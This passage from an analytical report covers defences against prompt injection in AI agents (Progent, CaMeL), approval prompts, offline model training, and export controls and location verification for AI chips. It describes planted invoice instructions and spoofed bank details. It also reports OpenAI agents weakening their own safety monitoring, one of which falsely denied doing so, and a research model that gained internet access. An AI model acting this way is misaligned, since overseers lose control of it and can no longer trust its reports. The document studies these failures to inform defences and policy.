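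On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The researchers eliminated these attacks with handwritten rules that specified which tools to trust. This is good evidence for using fixed lists when someone knows the job well enough to write one.

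These tests mainly used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and later models are harder to hijack even without Progent. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time with no added defence and 0.5% with Progent.

Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs. If a dishonest supplier increases its own invoice from £400 to £900, the agent may pay the right firm too much without breaking any rule. Progent also doesn't check what the agent writes to the user, so a planted instruction could still produce a misleading summary. The easiest version to install doesn't cover tools built into the agent, so it doesn't provide complete mediation.

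### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues developed in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A separate model reads material such as emails and can extract an amount or an account number, but cannot use tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools.

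In the invoice example, the instruction to forward other invoices has no effect because the planning model never reads it. The false bank details are harder to deal with because the plan may correctly tell the interpreter to pay the account on the invoice, but the attacker has changed that account. CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks these labels before each use of a tool. A policy could block payments to any account number that came from an email. Without such a policy, the interpreter would follow the plan and pay the attacker.

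CaMeL prevents nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Shi and colleagues, who are promoting a different design, object that CaMeL makes agents less useful and requires developers to change agents' internal workings. The loss probably depends on the task. It is easy to plan in advance how to pay one invoice, but much harder to plan how to do everything on a to-do list that the planning model can't read.

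Two later papers extend CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies it to groups of agents, where a planted instruction could otherwise spread when one agent passes its results to another. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. A company could use this to reject any plan that makes a payment without someone's prior approval.

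### Do people read approval prompts?

An approval prompt protects the user only if the user reads it. Tsai and Bagdasarian cite earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for confirmation tire people and lead them to grant more permissions than necessary. In their main experiments, neither they nor Shi and colleagues measured how often ordinary users accept an agent's prompts or whether users read them first.

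In the Progent results, a user who approved everything without reading it would have let through 1.0% of the attacks in AgentDojo, while careful human review stopped them all. The difference is small, presumably because the model writing the policies rarely proposed a dangerous permission. It could be much larger if attackers learned to deceive that model, because the user's decision would then be the last safeguard.

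Asking users for approval less often should help. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. OpenAI also tries to reserve prompts for risky actions. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that employees who use its coding agent, Codex, must generally turn on Auto-Review, which identifies potentially dangerous actions and refers them back to the user.

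The wording of a prompt probably matters too. "Allow payment?" gives the company's bookkeeper little reason to hesitate. The prompt would reveal the problem if it also stated that the account number appears only in today's email and differs from the one in the company's records.

### When an agent can change its own safeguards

An AI agent that can edit software may be able to change the software that restricts or monitors it, even if neither the user nor an attacker wants this to happen. Cars and drones don't change their own speed limiters or no-fly zones, so these safeguards only have to withstand people who want to go faster or fly somewhere forbidden.

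OpenAI reported two such cases in October 2026. Its agents interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one later falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that both cases occurred during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't consider them its most severe incidents.

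Two cases can't show how common this behaviour is, but they point to a weakness in task-based permissions, which depend on someone or something interpreting the task correctly. If the model that writes the policy misreads an instruction the same way the agent does, it will grant the permission that the agent shouldn't have. The false denial also means a user can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

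A fixed rule that no agent may change its monitoring would remove the need for interpretation. Progent supports such rules through "generic policies", which apply before the task's policy and take precedence over it. But engineers who maintain the monitoring software could then no longer give that work to an agent. The rule would also be hard to enforce if the agent could use a command line, which can change almost anything on a computer. Running the monitoring on a separate system that the agent can't access seems safer than relying on a rule.

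### Training without the live internet

OpenAI has adopted a fixed limit for models in training. In October 2026 it announced that it had moved the training of its most advanced models offline (*Securing our frontier model training environment*). These models use a stored copy of the web instead, according to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026). IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) gives OpenAI's reasons as the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

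The change followed several security incidents, including one on 20 September in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. Monitoring alone was too slow to prevent the connection, which a reliable offline system would have made impossible.

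Because the limit covers all frontier training, nobody has to decide whether a particular exercise justifies a live connection. But a stored copy of the web doesn't include today's news, and a model can't use it to practise with a live service, such as a booking site whose prices and availability keep changing. Models trained this way may be less prepared for some of the work customers want agents to do.

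According to Kitson, OpenAI says the isolation is incomplete because some monitoring and testing still require outside connections. It also acknowledges that more powerful models may find unknown weaknesses. It plans to keep the restriction until it has developed stronger security. Anthropic has also turned off live web access for its internal evaluations.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The limit on a model's access is fixed only during training. When employees start using the model for everyday work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own training, classifiers and monitoring. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Its access therefore depends on its stage of development,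 which OpenAI can establish far more easily than a user's intent.

OpenAI has also built a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if the researchers didn't include a way to stop their own programs. The delay occurs because the system temporarily stores and reuses the results of permission checks instead of repeating them each time. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

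If the control system becomes unavailable, the models' output stops. This design, called failing closed, makes sense during training, where an outage mostly wastes time and computing power, but it would be riskier for an agent working for a customer. For example, if an agent stopped after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, the company might pay it twice.

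## Should limits on AI be built into the chips?

Adding a location check to exported AI chips seems worthwhile if the check only reports where a chip is. A remote off switch controlled by a government or manufacturer is harder to justify, because an error or a hack could shut down the computers of innocent customers. Fixed performance limits have achieved less than one might expect from their precise numbers, because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has repeatedly made useful products that fall just below them.

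Chips are a good test of capability caps and context-dependent restrictions because they are physical products, like cars and drones. Only a few companies can make chips, and they have to be physically shipped, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes both designs for chips. One proposal would use hardware to cap how many chips can work together, and another would make a chip behave differently, or shut off, depending on its location.

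### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, video gamers struggled to buy Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for games and now also used for AI. Many were going to people who mined Ethereum, a cryptocurrency then earned by running huge numbers of repetitive calculations. Nvidia responded by roughly halving the speed at which a new GPU, the RTX 3060, could mine Ethereum, without slowing games. Nvidia also had a commercial motive, because it began selling separate chips for miners.

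The limit applied to every owner in every country, as a built-in cap would, but it was a context-dependent restriction because it only took effect when the GPU and its software detected mining. A built-in cap on speed would have slowed games as well.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with the limit |
| March 2021 | Nvidia accidentally published software that removed the limit on some computers |
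| May 2021 | Nvidia introduced a stronger version and extended it to other GPUs |
| August 2021 | Developers of mining software recovered about 70% of full speed |
| May 2022 | Developers recovered full speed on most of the affected GPUs |
| September 2022 | Ethereum stopped using mining |

The original limit lasted less than a month, and the stronger one held completely for about three months and partly for about a year. Miners had a strong financial reason to defeat it, and most only had to download someone else's program. Ethereum abandoned mining only four months after the stronger limit failed. A year's delay can therefore be valuable, but it would be a poor safeguard against a danger that lasts longer.

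### How export limits led to new chips

The US government has tried to limit the chips that China can buy. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export a chip there if it reached two thresholds together. One was for the speed at which the chip exchanged data with other chips, 600 gigabytes per second. The other was for processing performance, set at 4,800:

**Processing performance = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation**

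Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 4,992, and its connections ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Because a chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, Nvidia could sell a version with slower connections, the A800, without one. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100.

| Chip | Processing performance | Connections to other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
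|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 |

Slower connections matter because developers train a large model on many chips that constantly exchange results. But the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers wrote software that kept the chips calculating while data moved between them. This made training less dependent on connection speed, so they didn't have to remove the limit.

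In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the threshold for connections. A chip needed a licence if its processing performance reached 4,800, or a lower figure if its performance was high for its area. This covered the A800 and H800, so Nvidia designed the H20, which scored just below 2,400, one of the lower thresholds.

The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, so it is much worse for training, but its memory is faster. When a trained model generates an answer, the main delay is often reading the model's weights from memory, so the H20 could do this about as well as the H100. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 too, because of the speed of its memory and its connections to other chips.

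The government then loosened its policy. It agreed to license the H20 that summer, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that H200 sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but don't seem to reduce China's efforts to make its own chips.

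*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, as of December 2026, the US government still considered exports of H200 chips to China case by case, though Nvidia had stopped selling them under licence. The company still made $2.4 billion in one quarter from selling less advanced chips in China. A bill before Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

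A precise threshold is easy to check, but it also lets chip designers design right up to it, and it can become outdated. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a worldwide limit of 10²⁰ operations per second for running an AI model, roughly 100,000 H100s at full theoretical speed, but accepts that better algorithms might make a lower limit necessary.

### Renting chips abroad

A cap on exported chips doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting more powerful ones in another country. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to restrict this. An overseas data centre now needs a US licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Data centres already above that limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

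If these points use the same scale as the export thresholds, 12 million is about 760 H100s. The rule adds up all the capacity a data centre supplies, so the data centre can't avoid the limit by renting out a larger number of weaker chips. But it has to know who its customers are and where they are headquartered, which makes this a context-dependent restriction despite the fixed number.

### Measuring distance by delay

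Limits on legal exports also do little against smuggled chips. Several groups have therefore proposed that chips include a way to verify their location. Satellite positioning, which drones use for geofencing, often works badly inside a data centre and is easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and a server in a known place.

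A signal in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, so:

**Maximum distance (km) = one-way delay (milliseconds) × 200**

IAPS gives the example of a Japanese company that buys a chip for a data centre in Tokyo, with the nearest server in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka and almost certainly not in China. If the company had resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the delay would be about 24.24 milliseconds. That delay would show only that the chip is within 4,848 km of Osaka, an area that includes Japan and much of China, so the authorities would need to investigate.

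A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply proves very little because signals often take indirect routes. IAPS found that a signal takes about as long to travel between Seoul and Shanghai as between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. As a result, honest owners with poor connections could look suspicious.

Using several servers narrows down the location. A shorter proposal, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how the system would work:

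1. The operator sets up servers in known places, with more of them near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The servers measure delays between one another to learn how delay relates to distance in each region.
3. The chip's owner allows it to communicate with the servers.
4. The chip proves its identity with a secret key that the manufacturer stored in it.
5. Each server sends about 20 signals and keeps the shortest delay, since the others may include congestion.
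6. The system combines the distances to find the area where the chip must be.
7. It repeats the check over hours or days and flags the chip only if the readings are consistently suspicious.

Estimates of location accuracy vary. The shorter proposal cites a European test with 80 servers in which the median error was under 100 km. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not neighbouring data centres, and it may be too imprecise near a border.

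The system would be cheap compared with the chips. IAPS estimates that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, with at most a few dozen servers if the aim is only to show that chips are outside restricted countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated the technique on H100s.

IAPS expects location verification to deter companies that fear getting caught, but accepts that a sophisticated adversary, such as a state, could probably deceive it. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone who has the chip might be able to extract its secret key. They propose identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead. In small tests, this method was up to 100% accurate.

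### What happens when a chip doesn't answer?

A chip that stops responding may be in a smuggler's hands, but its owner may also have unplugged it, a firewall may be blocking the signal, or the data centre may be kept offline for security.

If a chip can't verify its location, the mildest response is to report the failure so that someone can investigate. IAPS also describes "region locking", in which the chip stops working. Printer manufacturers already do something like this with ink cartridges. A less drastic version would slow the chip's connections to other chips until the owner explains the failure. Nvidia permanently slowed these connections in the A800.

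Suppose a system checks 100,000 chips and one in a thousand fails the check on a given day for an innocent reason. If the system only reports failures, someone has to make about 100 enquiries. If it shuts down every chip that fails, about 100 working chips stop. This can hold up thousands more, because chips training a model together depend on each other's results. The shorter proposal would therefore allow automatic slowing or deactivation only after thorough testing of the location checks.

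### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, relies on verification. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June 2026, would add a version of the act to the annual defence bill. The amendment would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of verifying whether exported AI chips have reached a forbidden destination. The department could accept inspections, formal statements from a trusted US company that controls the chips, or signal-delay checks, so a data centre without an internet connection could still comply.

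The requirement to report failures seems to have become weaker. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March 2026 version under which the department's final rule had to require companies to report chips that failed verification. Huizenga's version says that the rule "may include" this requirement. If the rule leaves it out, nobody would have to tell the government when a chip fails its check. Rehman also says that the original bill allowed only 180 days, and that inspections should be unannounced because an operator who knows the date can hide the evidence.

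The bill is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Congress had not yet released the final text, so these details could change.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia has moved in the same direction. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Its use was optional, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*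 (2026) adds that Nvidia will keep inspecting customers' sites.

The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia hasn't said what share of its chips that is, when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses. The software relies on signed reports, which, according to Voltgrid News, work only on Blackwell and newer chips. If so, the software can't verify the many H100s and H200s already in use.

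This weakens the argument that tracking is impractical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately replied "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't comment on Foster's account.

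### How much smuggling is there?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged in Congress on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The amount is uncertain. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill of that name, cites an estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* mentions reports of more than $1 billion of Nvidia GPUs in three months.

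Prosecutions give firmer figures, though these are allegations until a court decides. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting US servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. The summary also describes a letter from three security companies supporting the bill. The companies acknowledged that they would profit because they develop tracking technology.

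Location checks would not catch every kind of diversion. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites allegations that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Tracking software in Nvidia's products would not have detected those chips.

### Reporting a location or disabling a chip

Much of the dispute is about disabling chips remotely. In August 2025, after China accused Nvidia of putting backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in its chips, the company said its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Nvidia argued that hackers could also use a backdoor.

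The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. A researcher found a serious flaw in it a year later, and hardly anyone adopted it. The comparison is reasonable for a kill switch, since an attacker who took control of one could disable chips used by hospitals and power companies as well as smuggled ones. It is less convincing for a delay check, which reveals roughly where a chip is but not what it is calculating. Software experts told Nellis and Martina (*Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*) that Nvidia could verify location without making its products less secure.

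Huizenga's version of the bill does not ban kill switches, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it explicitly forbids them. It says only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a feature that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The department could still require stronger measures later, after studying ways to prevent unauthorised use. It would have to give priority to reducing cybersecurity risks when it did so, but a clear ban on kill switches would reassure foreign buyers more.

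Those buyers matter because they might turn to Chinese suppliers instead. Supporters reply that tracking could increase exports, since the government could approve sales to countries it would otherwise consider too risky. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, who complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". But he would gladly promise to use Nvidia's software if it helped those customers get approval. He might be less willing to sell servers that a foreign government could switch off.

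The best argument for disabling chips is that a report may not be enough. A smuggler backed by a state may not care about getting caught, and the authorities can't easily recover a chip from a data centre in China. Keep the Future Human proposes chips that need regular permission to keep running, so a regulator could stop them by withholding it. This would work even if nobody knew where the chips were. However, an outage or a mistaken decision could also stop legitimate users, and an order like the one that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 could shut down whole data centres. Those risks might be acceptable under an international agreement to prevent a catastrophe, but they seem excessive for enforcing export rules.

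Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be running an American company's cloud service or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Nvidia now reportedly asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before allocating them chips, which would help if the lists name the real users.
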